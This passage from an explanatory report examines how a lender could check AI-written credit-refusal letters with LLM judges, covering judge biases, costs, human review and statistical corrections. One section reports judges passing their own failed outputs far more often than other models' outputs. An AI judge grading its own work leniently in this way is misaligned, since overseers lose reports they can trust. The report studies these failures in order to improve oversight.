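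| Whole dialogues | 65% | 47–57% | 38–52% |
| Long answers to questions | 55% | 65–72% | 69–72% |
| Chatbot replies about set topics | 62% | 59–66% | 61–69% |
| Chatbot replies in character | 73% | 58–61% | 49–58% |

Every automated judge beat the typical human rater on long answers, and several also did on replies about set topics. All of them did much worse than the typical rater on whole dialogues and on replies in character. The comparison is slightly uneven, because each rater was scored against an average that included one fewer rating than the average used for the judges.

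Beating a human rater may also mean less than it seems. A "judge" that knew only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written each long answer, without reading it, was right 68% of the time, and no automated judge did significantly better. The lender should likewise compare its judge with a simple rule that ignores the text, such as passing every letter. If that rule would be 99% accurate, a judge's 96% accuracy is unimpressive, and only its sensitivity and specificity show whether it is useful.

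Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects to the common practice of measuring a judge's agreement with people on a convenient set of examples, declaring the judge valid and then no longer asking people. High agreement does not prove that the judge measures what the experts measure, and a judge with high average agreement can still do badly on some criteria. Kim proposes that teams permanently continue to have people rate a smaller sample and use those ratings to correct the judge's estimates.

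### Order, length and formatting

Early research on LLM judges found that many favoured whichever of two answers came first. This bias has shrunk in text-only judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, on pairs of answers that deserved a tie. No model scored above 0.04 for position bias, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (always choosing the answer in the same position). *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that handle images as well as text still vary widely in how sensitive they are to order.

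Length had mixed effects in Soumik's tests. Llama 3.3 favoured padded answers, with a score of 0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter version (−0.12). Formatting had the largest effect. Four of the five models strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content (0.40 to 0.76). This doesn't seem to reflect better readability, because two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average.

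Better prompting helped some models. Soumik had judges score five criteria, reason step by step and compare each pair twice, in opposite orders. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points. The highest agreement any model reached was 71%, on 400 pairs where judges could also declare a tie.

The lender's judge marks one letter at a time, so the order of two answers can't affect its verdicts, but length and formatting still could. The lender can test for this by taking letters with known marks, adding harmless padding or bullet points, and counting how many verdicts change.

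### When the judge resembles the writer

Models tend to grade their own outputs too leniently. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with objective criteria that software could check, such as whether a response avoids commas or a program passes a particular test. They therefore knew when a model acting as judge had wrongly passed an output. Some of the 12 judges were more than 50% more likely to make this mistake when the output was their own.

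GPT-5 showed the most extreme bias toward its own output when judging computer code. It gave the right verdict 97% of the time, but was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. A judge can therefore be accurate overall and still be strongly biased. On simple writing instructions, the bias was much weaker and was statistically clear for only two of the judges. Taking a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

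*AI Evals* is less strict, and says it is usually fine to use the same model for the task and the judging, as long as the judge agrees with human labels on a held-out test set. This is reasonable for the lender's routine monitoring. If the test letters come from the same model that writes the live ones, any favouritism will already show up as lower sensitivity. It is riskier when the lender compares two letter-writing models, because a judge related to one of them could skew the result in that model's favour.

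A judge from another company may still make the same mistakes as the model it grades. Kim and colleagues examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark the wrong answer as right, so judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

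*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) raises the same concern about medical text, where a judge may give a high score to text containing an error that its whole model family fails to detect. At the lender, both models might misread "insufficient credit experience" as a history of missed payments. The writer would then put that error in the letter, and the judge would not flag it.

Adding judges brings less protection than one would hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on tasks such as deciding whether one statement follows from another, which is close to what the lender's judge does. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges and did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge.

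Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar overlap in errors between LLM judges and decision models, despite their different designs. In the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also made these errors.

Disagreement between judges is still a useful sign that a human should read a letter. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the letter is sound because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains, comparing models' answers doesn't reveal an error they consistently share.

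### What happens when faults are rare

Suppose the lender's judge has a sensitivity of 90%, higher than the automated check in the first example, and the same specificity of 95%. Each month it correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 faulty explanations and wrongly flags 4,950 (5%) of the 99,000 sound ones. Only 900 of its 5,850 flags are correct, a precision of about 15%.

In validation, on a test set of 100 faulty and 100 sound letters, the same judge would flag 90 of the faulty letters and five of the sound ones, for a much higher precision of 95%. The difference comes only from the proportion of faulty letters, so the lender should take sensitivity and specificity from the test set and calculate precision using the real failure rate.

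The table shows how precision depends on the failure rate, with sensitivity held at 90%:

| Failure rate | Faulty letters caught | Precision at 95% specificity | Precision at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500 | 49% | 83% |
| 1% | 900 | 15% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 2% | 8% |

At the lender's failure rate, improving specificity would raise precision more than improving sensitivity. Even a judge that caught every faulty letter would have a precision of only 17% if its specificity stayed at 95%. At such low precision, the lender should not automatically withdraw or rewrite flagged letters, because most of them are sound.

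Adding a second judge would improve precision much less if the two judges tended to make the same errors. If their errors were independent and the lender acted only on letters that both flagged, false alarms would fall from 4,950 to about 250. The pair would still catch 810 faulty letters, so precision would rise to about 77%. But if the second judge repeated 90% of the first one's false alarms, which is plausible given how often models share errors, 4,455 false alarms would remain and precision could not exceed 17%.

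Reading the false alarms is likely to help more. Many of them may have the same cause. For example, the judge may fail every letter that describes "revolving utilisation" in plain English. Explaining the term in the judge's prompt could then remove hundreds of false alarms, but the lender would have to measure the new judge's sensitivity and specificity on letters that weren't used to make the change.

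## What do human and automated checks cost, and what do they cover?

Only about 15% of the letters that the lender's automated judge flags are faulty, so people have to read the flagged letters before anyone acts on them. That reading costs far more than the software, but checking every letter automatically and reading the flagged ones still costs much less per fault found than reading letters at random.

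### A cost model

The monthly cost of a checking programme has four parts:

Cost = S/T + N·a + R·c + M·h

- S is the cost of setting up the automated check, and T is the number of months before the lender has to set it up again.
- N is the number of letters the software checks, and a is the price of each check.
- R is the number of letters people read, and c is the cost of each reading.
- M is the number of faulty letters that nobody catches, and h is the average harm each one does, in dollars.

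Suppose the judge has sensitivity s and specificity t, and checks N letters, of which a fraction p are faulty. It flags N(ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)) letters and misses Np(1 − s) faulty ones.

Suppose that each human reading costs $7.50, each automated check costs one cent, and reviewers make no mistakes. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, as before. Leaving out set-up and harm for now, the lender has these options:

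| Programme | Checked by software | Read by people | Monthly cost | Faulty letters found | Cost per faulty letter found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 0 | 100,000 | $750,000 | 1,000 | $750 |
| Read a random sample | 0 | 1,522 | $11,415 | 15 | $750 |
| Check everything, read the flagged letters | 100,000 | 5,850 | $44,875 | 900 | $50 |

When people read letters at random, each fault costs $750 to find, however many letters they read, because on average only one letter in 100 is faulty. If the failure rate fell to 0.1%, each fault would cost $7,500 to find. Among flagged letters, one in every six or seven is faulty, so finding each fault costs about $49 in reading, plus $1 in automated checks.

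The judge leaves 100 faulty letters among the 94,150 it passes. Reading all of those would cost another $706,125, or about $7,060 for each extra fault found. The harm from a false reason includes complaints, possible penalties and an applicant working on the wrong problem. The lender may find it hard to put a dollar figure on that harm, but it only needs to decide whether the figure is above or below $7,060. If a missed faulty letter does $500 of harm on average, it is worth reading the flagged letters but not the rest.

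These break-even figures assume that catching a fault prevents all of the harm. If the letter has already gone out and a correction prevents only half of the harm, the figures double.

The judge's 100% coverage also applies to only one criterion, whether the reasons match the scoring record. Suppose the lender adds three more judges for other criteria, and each of the four wrongly flags a different 5% of the sound letters. The extra checks would cost only $3,000, but people would have to read 19,800 sound letters a month, which would cost $148,500.

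### Wages and model prices

The median US compliance officer earned $38.81 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Compliance Officers*, a page of the agency's occupational handbook. At that wage, $7.50 pays for nearly 12 minutes. If reading a letter takes five minutes, the wages come to $3.23, which leaves $4.27 for benefits, supervision, training and breaks. Customer service representatives earn an average of $46,590 a year, or about $22 an hour, according to the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), whose wage figures exclude overtime and the cost of benefits. The lender could therefore save money by having representatives check simple things such as layout.

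The price of one cent per automated check is an assumption. The real price depends on the model and on how much text it reads and writes. This figure has little effect on the comparison, because at ten cents a check the cost per fault found would rise only from $50 to $60.

Model prices are also falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

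Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found prices fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found falls of 3.2-fold and 24.5-fold on two mathematics tests. Roodman and Bye's own figures come from mathematics, science and games, and they call benchmarks an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. The cost of marking refusal letters could change at a different rate.

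Another 13-fold fall in the judge's price would save the lender only about $920 of its $44,875 a month, because nearly all of the rest pays for people to read flagged letters. The lender would gain more from paying for a judge that raises fewer false alarms. A judge with 99% specificity at ten cents a check would cut the number of flagged letters to 1,890 and the monthly cost to about $24,000, or $27 per fault found.

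Automated checking sometimes saves much less over human reading. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how TikTok labels videos that may break its rules. It estimates that a commercial model would cost 34% to 51% as much per video as a human annotator, while a model running on TikTok's own computers costs about 7% as much. Each video check has to cover 16 frames, the accompanying text and a long list of rules. If the lender's check cost 34% as much as a human reading, or $2.55, it would cost $332 per fault found, which is still less than half the cost per fault of reading at random.

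### The cost of setting up a judge

Setting up a judge also takes human time. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five sets of examples, 2,130 in total, that the digital bank Nubank used to build judges for a chatbot that answers questions about card deliveries. Three analysts labelled each example and explained their reasons, and the majority label counted as the correct answer. At the lender's price of $7.50 per reading, those 6,390 labels would cost about $48,000.

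Nubank then used software to rewrite the judges' instructions until the judges agreed more closely with the analysts. On examples held back for testing, the four judges with published results were right 73% to 89% of the time. All four had done worse with their original, handwritten instructions. With those instructions, one judge was right 69% of the time, but would have scored 78% by always giving the more common answer.

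The lender must also pay to find faulty letters for testing its judge, because they are rare. Finding 100 of them by reading at random would mean reading about 10,000 letters, at a cost of $75,000. If the judge then lasted a year, set-up would add $6,250 a month and raise the cost per fault found from $50 to $57. If the lender changed its letter-writing model every quarter and had to repeat the set-up each time, the cost per fault found would be $78.

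The lender can avoid much of this expense by saving the faulty letters it finds in its monthly random samples, but at 15 a month it would take almost seven months to collect 100.

### Imperfect judges and reviewers

The next table changes the judge's sensitivity and keeps everything else the same, again leaving out set-up.

| Sensitivity | Letters read | Monthly cost | Faulty letters found | Faulty letters missed | Cost per faulty letter found |
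|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,450 | $41,875 | 500 | 500 | $84 |
| 70% | 5,650 | $43,375 | 700 | 300 | $62 |
| 90% | 5,850 | $44,875 | 900 | 100 | $50 |
| 99% | 5,940 | $45,550 | 990 | 10 | $46 |

The judge's sensitivity has little effect on the monthly cost because reviewers spend most of their reading time on false alarms. A judge that misses half of the faulty letters costs slightly less to run than one that misses a tenth, so a manager who watches only the budget would never notice that it was missing more of them.

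Reviewers' mistakes raise the cost per fault found for every programme. If reviewers miss 30% of the faulty letters they read, the judge and reviewers together find 630 of the 1,000, at $71 each. Reviewers who read everything find 700, at $1,071 each. The cost gap could be wider in practice, since people tend to miss fewer faults when faults are common, as they are in the flagged pile.

A second reader could catch some of the faults the first reviewer missed. Rereading the 5,220 flagged letters that the first reviewer passed would cost $39,150. If the second reader also catches 70% of faulty letters, and the two readers' mistakes are independent, this would find 189 more faulty letters at about $207 each. The true cost per faulty letter is probably higher, because the second reader is more likely to miss faults that the first missed. But even at twice that cost, rereading these letters would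 be a cheaper way to find faults than reading random ones.

### Why the lender still needs a random sample

The lender needs a random sample to find out what the judge misses. If the judge's sensitivity dropped from 90% to 50% after an update, the number of flagged letters would fall from 5,850 to 5,450, which could look like an improvement in the letters. In a random sample of 1,522 letters, reviewers would find seven or eight faulty ones that the judge had passed, up from one or two. The sample brings the total monthly cost to about $56,000.

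This problem has occurred in practice. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes judges that Meta uses to check AI agents that answer customers for businesses. Luo and Gao score each judge by adding its sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. The lender's judge would score 0.85.

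Meta's automated judges had run for more than a year before anyone compared their verdicts on live conversations with those of independent auditors. In that comparison, the judges scored −0.022 on failures where the agent could have helped the customer but didn't. The measures for each part of the system had looked acceptable, and the people working alongside the judges had been making up for their weakness.

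Over three more audits, the score rose to 0.22, 0.33 and then 0.55. Meta changed the judges, the guidelines and the reviewers' training during the same period, so it is unclear from these figures which change helped most. On a second type of failure, where the business had not supplied the information the agent needed, the judges' score rose from 0.30 to 0.69, above the human reviewers' 0.55. Luo and Gao suggest that software may be well suited to checking facts systematically against a business's records, a task similar to comparing a letter with a scoring record. They give no margins of error for these scores.

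### Confidence thresholds

Some judges return the probability that a letter is faulty instead of a pass or fail, so the lender can work out which letters are worth reading. A letter is worth reading if that probability, multiplied by the harm that catching the fault would prevent, is more than the cost of the reading. If a reading costs $7.50 and catching a fault would prevent $500 of harm, people should read every letter with more than a 1.5% chance of being faulty. If the harm is $5,000, the threshold falls to 0.15%.

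This works only if the judge's probabilities are accurate. To test them, the lender could read 200 letters that the judge scored at about 5% and check whether about ten are faulty. If 30 are, the judge's probabilities for those letters are too low, and the threshold should be lower.

TikTok accepts its model's label when the model's confidence that a video breaks a rule is above a high threshold or below a low one. A person labels the videos in between, and if that person disagrees with the model, a second person casts the deciding vote. For more subjective rules, such as those on sexually suggestive content, TikTok used to have two people label every video, and a third if they disagreed. The model now replaces one of the first two.

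Chen and colleagues looked for the thresholds that let the model label as many videos as possible while keeping the labels at least as accurate as those from people alone. The system reduced human labour by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotions. With TikTok's own models, total costs fell by 25%, 48% and 79%.

People scored an F1 of only 0.73 on the first of these categories, so a model that matches them still gets many labels wrong. TikTok uses the labels to train other models and measure how common violations are, but does not remove a video based on these labels alone. Quality staff also check a random sample of the labels that no person has seen. When labelling sexually suggestive content, the model wrongly flagged 13.2% of acceptable videos in the language group where it performed worst, compared with 8.6% overall. The lender should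 likewise compare error rates between groups of applicants before it lets software pass more letters that no person has read.

TikTok decided against replacing the human reviewers with more models, because a second or third model usually gave the same label as the first.

Meta also brings in another person when its judge and a reviewer disagree. The first reviewer doesn't see the judge's verdict, but the person who settles the disagreement sees both verdicts and the judge's reasons. Luo and Gao tested how accurately each arrangement identified whether two of Meta's agents had completed the customer's task:

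| | Judge alone | Reviewer alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 75.6% | 67.9% | 82.1% |
| Agent B | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

The combined process was more accurate for both agents, but the results have no margins of error and come from one company. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from combining people with software, because the combined process added another, usually stronger, reviewer for disputed cases.

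A second reviewer would save the lender less work than these examples suggest. A careful first reviewer would disagree with the judge on all 4,950 false alarms, and sending those letters to a second reviewer would cost about $37,000 a month. The lender could limit second reviews to letters that the judge rates as very likely to be faulty, or reduce the number of false alarms first.

### Which cases should people read first?

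If reviewers can't read every flagged letter, the obvious approach is to start with those most likely to be faulty. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this can waste reviewers' time, because some likely errors are trivial or hard to fix. They propose ranking each item by

r × c × h / q

where r is the chance that the item is wrong, c is how readily a reviewer could put it right, h is the severity of the error and q is the cost of the review. The letters c and h therefore have different meanings here from those in the cost model.

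The invented figures below apply this to three kinds of flagged letter, with severity measured in dollars of harm.

| Possible fault | Chance it is faulty | Chance that review can fix it | Harm | Cost of review | Expected benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong layout | 60% | 100% | $5 | $2 | $1.50 |
| Credit bureau's data is about someone else | 40% | 20% | $800 | $30 | $2.13 |
| False reason for refusal | 15% | 100% | $500 | $7.50 | $10.00 |

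Ranking by risk alone would put the layout errors first and the false reasons last. Ranking by expected benefit reverses the order.

Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. They had planted errors in half of the answers. They compared ranking the answers by risk with ranking them by benefit, assuming capacity to review 144. Almost all the answers selected under either ranking were wrong, but the available evidence could fix about 102 of those selected by benefit, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk.

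That result comes largely from how the team designed the test. The researchers chose the values for how easily each type of error could be fixed, giving 1.00 to a wrong number and 0.09 to an overstated claim. They then used fixed rules, also based on the type of error, to decide which errors counted as repairable. No human reviewers took part. The method usually kept its advantage when the team varied the values at random, but lost it when the team raised them all by a fixed amount. Half of the test answers were wrong, compared with 1% of the lender's letters, although the method also did better in a version of the test with 5% wrong.

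Ranking by benefit also raised the share of wrong answers left unfound, weighted by severity, from 55% to 67%. The queue favoured errors that were easy to fix, and the researchers had rated many of these as less severe. In the main test, reviewers following the queue would not have seen any of the overstated claims.

The lender could reduce this problem by counting referrals and held letters as benefits, as well as immediate corrections. A reviewer who cannot tell whether the credit bureau's data is about the right person can still hold the letter and ask a colleague to investigate, but the test gave no credit for holding an answer back or passing it to someone else. The lender should also set a minimum priority for its most serious faults, so that many easy corrections never push them out of the queue.

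### What organisations do in practice

Many organisations still rely mainly on people to check their AI systems. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners who build AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks). Among survey respondents with systems in production or trials, 74% said people checked the outputs, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rules. Respondents could choose more than one method, and 39% combined a judge with human checking.

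Only 31 people answered this question, and the researchers recruited many of them through their own networks and events. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% range for the 74% figure would run from 57% to 86%. The 74% also covers several roles, including experts who approve an action before it takes effect and users who check their own results, so it does not show how many organisations review a sample of outputs after release.

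In the interviews, every team that used an LLM judge also used human review, and some sent low-confidence outputs to experts and randomly sampled the high-confidence ones. Teams described the cost of running their models as negligible compared with experts' pay, which fits the lender's figures. They often relied on people because they had no other quick way to check whether an output was right. One team working on insurance approvals learned of errors only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

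Van der Maden and colleagues found a similar pattern in their interviews with practitioners, who wanted automated evaluation that could handle large volumes but still relied heavily on developers' intuition, user feedback and expert assessment.

Pan and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2025, and models have since become cheaper and more capable. In their 2026 accounts, Nubank, Meta and TikTok describe a larger role for software, though all three kept people involved. Nubank's chatbot hands a conversation to a person when it has low confidence in its answer, cannot retrieve the data it needs or meets a situation outside its instructions. These are large companies describing their own systems, so their accounts are better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

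Human checking needs regular upkeep. Meta tests its reviewers every two weeks on cases with known answers and has reassigned reviewers more than 70 times as a result. In one product, reviewers and their process caught only 24% of the cases where a business had not supplied enough information. That rose to 81% after an investigation.

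## How can a small human sample correct automated scores?

The lender's judge flags 5,850 of the month's 100,000 letters, so a manager who counted every flag as a failure would report a failure rate of 5.85% when the true rate is 1%. The lender could estimate the rate using only letters that people read, but it already has 100,000 automated verdicts, which carry some information about how many letters are faulty. Combining the two sources can reduce the amount of reading, although for faults this rare the saving is small unless people read more of the flagged letters.

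### Working back from the flag rate

Medical screening tests also miss cases and raise false alarms, and in 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for both. Flags come from faulty letters that the judge catches and from sound letters that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − failure rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the failure rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

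failure rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the lender gets (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1%.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the correction to LLM judges and criticise the common practice of reporting the raw score. They show that the raw score overstates low true rates and understates high ones. The lender's judge would overstate any failure rate below one third.

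The correction works only if the lender knows the judge's current sensitivity and specificity. In the table below, the lender keeps using 90% for sensitivity and 95% for specificity after something has changed.

| What has changed | True failure rate | Flag rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 5.85% | 1.0% |
| The failure rate doubles | 2% | 6.70% | 2.0% |
| Specificity falls to 94% | 1% | 6.84% | 2.2% |
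| Specificity rises to 96% | 1% | 4.86% | −0.2% |
| Sensitivity falls to 50% | 1% | 5.45% | 0.5% |

A one-point fall in specificity looks like a doubling of faults, and a one-point rise produces an impossible negative rate. Analysts usually replace negative results with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when it used the correction to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers were similar. Its classifier's specificity was estimated at 96.8% from 94 examples, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. That uncertainty may be tolerable when counting something common, but it would make the correction useless for estimating a 1% failure rate.

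Even the 1,485 sound letters in the lender's monthly sample are too few to estimate the judge's specificity precisely. They are consistent with any value from 93.8% to 96%, and across that range the corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to 2.2%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the margin of error that includes the uncertainty in both sensitivity and specificity, and for the lender the margin is about 1.3 percentage points either way. If the lender ignored the judge and counted the faulty letters in the same sample, the margin would be about half a percentage point.

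Lee and colleagues also suggest labelling a small pilot set, about ten examples of each kind, and then spending the remaining labels on whichever kind would narrow the range most. The lender would spend them on sound letters, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from specificity, but it would still need to label about 10,000 sound letters to reach a half-point margin.

### Borrowing error rates from another system

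Labels are expensive, so an organisation may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when those rates no longer apply. The correction divides by J, the same score that Meta uses for its judges, so any mistake in the assumed error rates is also divided by J. With the lender's J of 0.85, a one-point mistake in specificity shifts the estimate by about 1.2 points. If J were 0.3, the shift would be about 3.3 points.

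Fiedler tested this on two language models answering exam-style questions. In biology, both judges were much better at marking one model's answers than the other's. One judge had a J of 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Applying a single set of error rates to both models produced a confident but wrong estimate of which model was more accurate. In mathematics, where the judges' error rates were more similar for the two models, the estimates were fairly accurate.

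The lender would run this risk if it used the judge to choose between two letter-writing models and had human labels for only one of them. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference. That requires human labels for both, which removes much of the saving from reuse.

### Scoring everything and reviewing a random part

The lender can draw a fresh random sample of letters each month instead of relying on old error rates. The judge scores every letter, people review the sample, and the lender uses the average difference between their marks and the judge's to correct the judge's total. Kim describes this as a two-stage design. Because the lender sets each letter's chance of review, it doesn't have to guess why some letters have human marks and others don't.

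Suppose people read 1,500 random letters with these results:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters people read | 100 | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| Letters people fail | 16 | 2 | 18 |

Human reviewers marked 1.2% of the sample as failures and the automated judge flagged 6.67% of it, so the judge's rate was 5.47 percentage points too high. Subtracting that from the judge's 5.85% rate for the whole month gives an estimated failure rate of 0.38%.

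In *Prediction-powered inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. They call the average error in the predictions the "rectifier". They proved that the range the method produces has the stated chance of containing the true value however bad the predictions are, because a bad model produces a large or noisy rectifier.

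In one example, "Prediction-powered inference" estimates the share of galaxies with spiral arms from over a million images that volunteers had labelled. Showing that the share was above 20% took 189 human labels with a model's predictions and 449 without them. For deforestation in the Amazon, the figures were 21 and 35. Treating the predictions as true measurements gave a range that missed the right answer in every example in the paper.

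The lender's estimate of 0.38% is still worse than the 1.2% given by the human marks alone. The method is right on average, but the estimate from any one sample can be far off. This sample happened to include 100 flagged letters, when about 88 were expected. Because false alarms are so much more common than faults, this small excess moved the estimate by almost a full percentage point.

A flag should count for less than a whole fault, because people failed only 16% of the flagged letters they read. They failed 0.14% of the passed ones. Applying those shares to the whole month gives 936 faulty letters among the 5,850 flagged and about 134 among the 94,150 passed, a total of 1,070, or 1.07%. Statisticians call this kind of adjustment tuning, and they call the tuned method PPI++. If the judge's verdicts are worthless, tuning gives them almost no weight and the estimate relies almost entirely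 on the human marks.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that the tuned method is the most precise of these options when there are only two possible marks, and that the Rogan-Gladen correction is the least precise. Putting the lender's figures into their formulas, and treating the judge's flag rate as exact, gives the number of random letters that people must read for a half-point margin:

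| Method | Human reviews needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | About 10,200 |
| Untuned human-judge difference | About 7,400 |
| Human marks alone | 1,522 |
| Tuned human-judge difference | About 1,320 |

Using the judge badly is much worse than not using it. The human and the judge disagree on 5% of letters, but only 1% are faulty, so the difference between their marks has almost five times the variance of the human mark alone.

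Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, with human labels for 10% of the pairs. The tuned method gave ranges 27 to 30 percentage points wide for how often one model won. The Rogan-Gladen ranges were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out very little. The lender's judge is much better than the poor ones in that test, but the lender's faults are also far rarer than any the researchers simulated.

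One advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that it stays accurate when the failure rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates don't. Suppose the failure rate doubles to 2% and the lender has no new human marks. The correction still gives the right answer, as the first table shows. The tuned method would apply last month's failure shares, 15% of flagged letters and 0.1% of passed ones, and give 1.13%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer versions of their method for such shifts, but the user has to know what kind of shift has occurred. Monitoring is needed partly because nobody knows this in advance, so there is good reason to pay for a new human-marked sample every month.

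### How many reviews does the judge save?

Kim turns the two-stage design into a formula for planning. It needs three inputs:

- n* is the number of human reviews the lender would need without a judge.
- N is the number of letters the judge scores.
- R² measures how well the judge's verdicts predict the human marks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

If people review n of the N letters, and σ² is the variance of the human marks, the design matches the precision of n* human reviews when

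σ²/n* = (1/N) × [σ² + (N/n − 1) × σ²(1 − R²)]

The first term in the square brackets is the variance if people had read everything. The second is the penalty for relying on the judge, which grows as people read a smaller share or as the judge predicts their marks less well. Cancelling σ² and solving for n gives

n = n*(1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n*/N)

In Kim's example, an evaluator needs the precision of 200 human reviews and has a judge with an R² of 0.70. With 2,000 automated scores, the evaluator needs n = 200 × 0.30 / (1 − 0.70 × 200/2,000) = 60 / 0.93 ≈ 64.5, or 65 human reviews. An evaluator who can collect 100 human reviews needs only 400 automated scores.

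As N grows, the denominator approaches 1 and n falls toward n*(1 − R²), which is 60 in Kim's example. More automated scoring cannot reduce the number of human reviews below this limit. It helps most when the judge is good. With a target of 100 reviews, doubling the automated scores from 200 to 400 reduces the human reviews from 33 to 25 if R² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if R² is 0.1.

The lender is closer to the second case. For pass/fail marks,

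R² = f(1 − f)J² / (g(1 − g))

where f is the failure rate and g is the flag rate. This gives 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.85² / (0.0585 × 0.9415), or about 0.13. The floor is 1,522 × 0.87, or about 1,324 reviews, and with 100,000 automated scores the lender needs 1,327. At $7.50 each, the 195 reviews it saves are worth about $1,460 a month, and the 100,000 automated checks cost $1,000. The judge earns its keep by finding faulty letters. It does little to make the failure rate cheaper to measure.

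R² depends on both the judge and how common faults are. On a validation set that is half faulty, the same judge would have an R² of 0.72. A lender that used this figure in the formula would plan for about 425 reviews a month and get a margin of 0.9 points instead of 0.5. Kim warns that a pilot study unlike the real data will lead to too few reviews, and suggests using a deliberately low R².

Kim also assumes that the human marks are right. If reviewers miss 30% of faulty letters and wrongly fail 1% of sound ones, as in an earlier example, every method here will reproduce their reported rate of about 1.7%. The lender can apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to its reviewers too: (0.0169 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1) = 1%. It could estimate their sensitivity from faulty letters planted in the queue, but it would also need a large number of known sound letters to estimate their specificity, which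 matters as much here as the judge's did.

### A limit on the savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that when people review a simple random sample, no method that gives the right answer on average can be more precise than the tuned method with the same judge. Even with unlimited automated scores, a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by a factor of at most 1/(1 − R²).

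They then assumed that the judge agrees with the correct mark no more often than the system's outputs are correct. Under that assumption, R² cannot exceed 0.5, so a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

The lender meets the condition because its judge marks 94.95% of letters correctly and 99% of letters are sound. The next table shows how the saving changes if the judge's specificity improves while its sensitivity stays at 90%.

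| Specificity | Letters judged correctly | R² | Human reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.95% | 0.13 | 1,327 |
| 99% | 98.91% | 0.42 | 885 |
| 99.9% | 99.80% | 0.81 | 295 |

Only the last judge is right more often than the letter writer, and only that judge saves more than half of the reviews. Even with that judge, 295 random letters would contain about three faulty ones, too few to trust the usual margin of error.

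A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that the lender will need fewer human reviews. Suppose an automated judge flagged 1% of the letters at random, matching the true failure rate. It would agree with the correct mark 98% of the time, but its flags would be unrelated to which letters were faulty. Its R² would be zero, and the lender would still need all 1,522 reviews.

In tests on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that pass/fail verdicts saved more than half of the labels only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. The models they tested are now old, but the proof does not depend on the choice of models.

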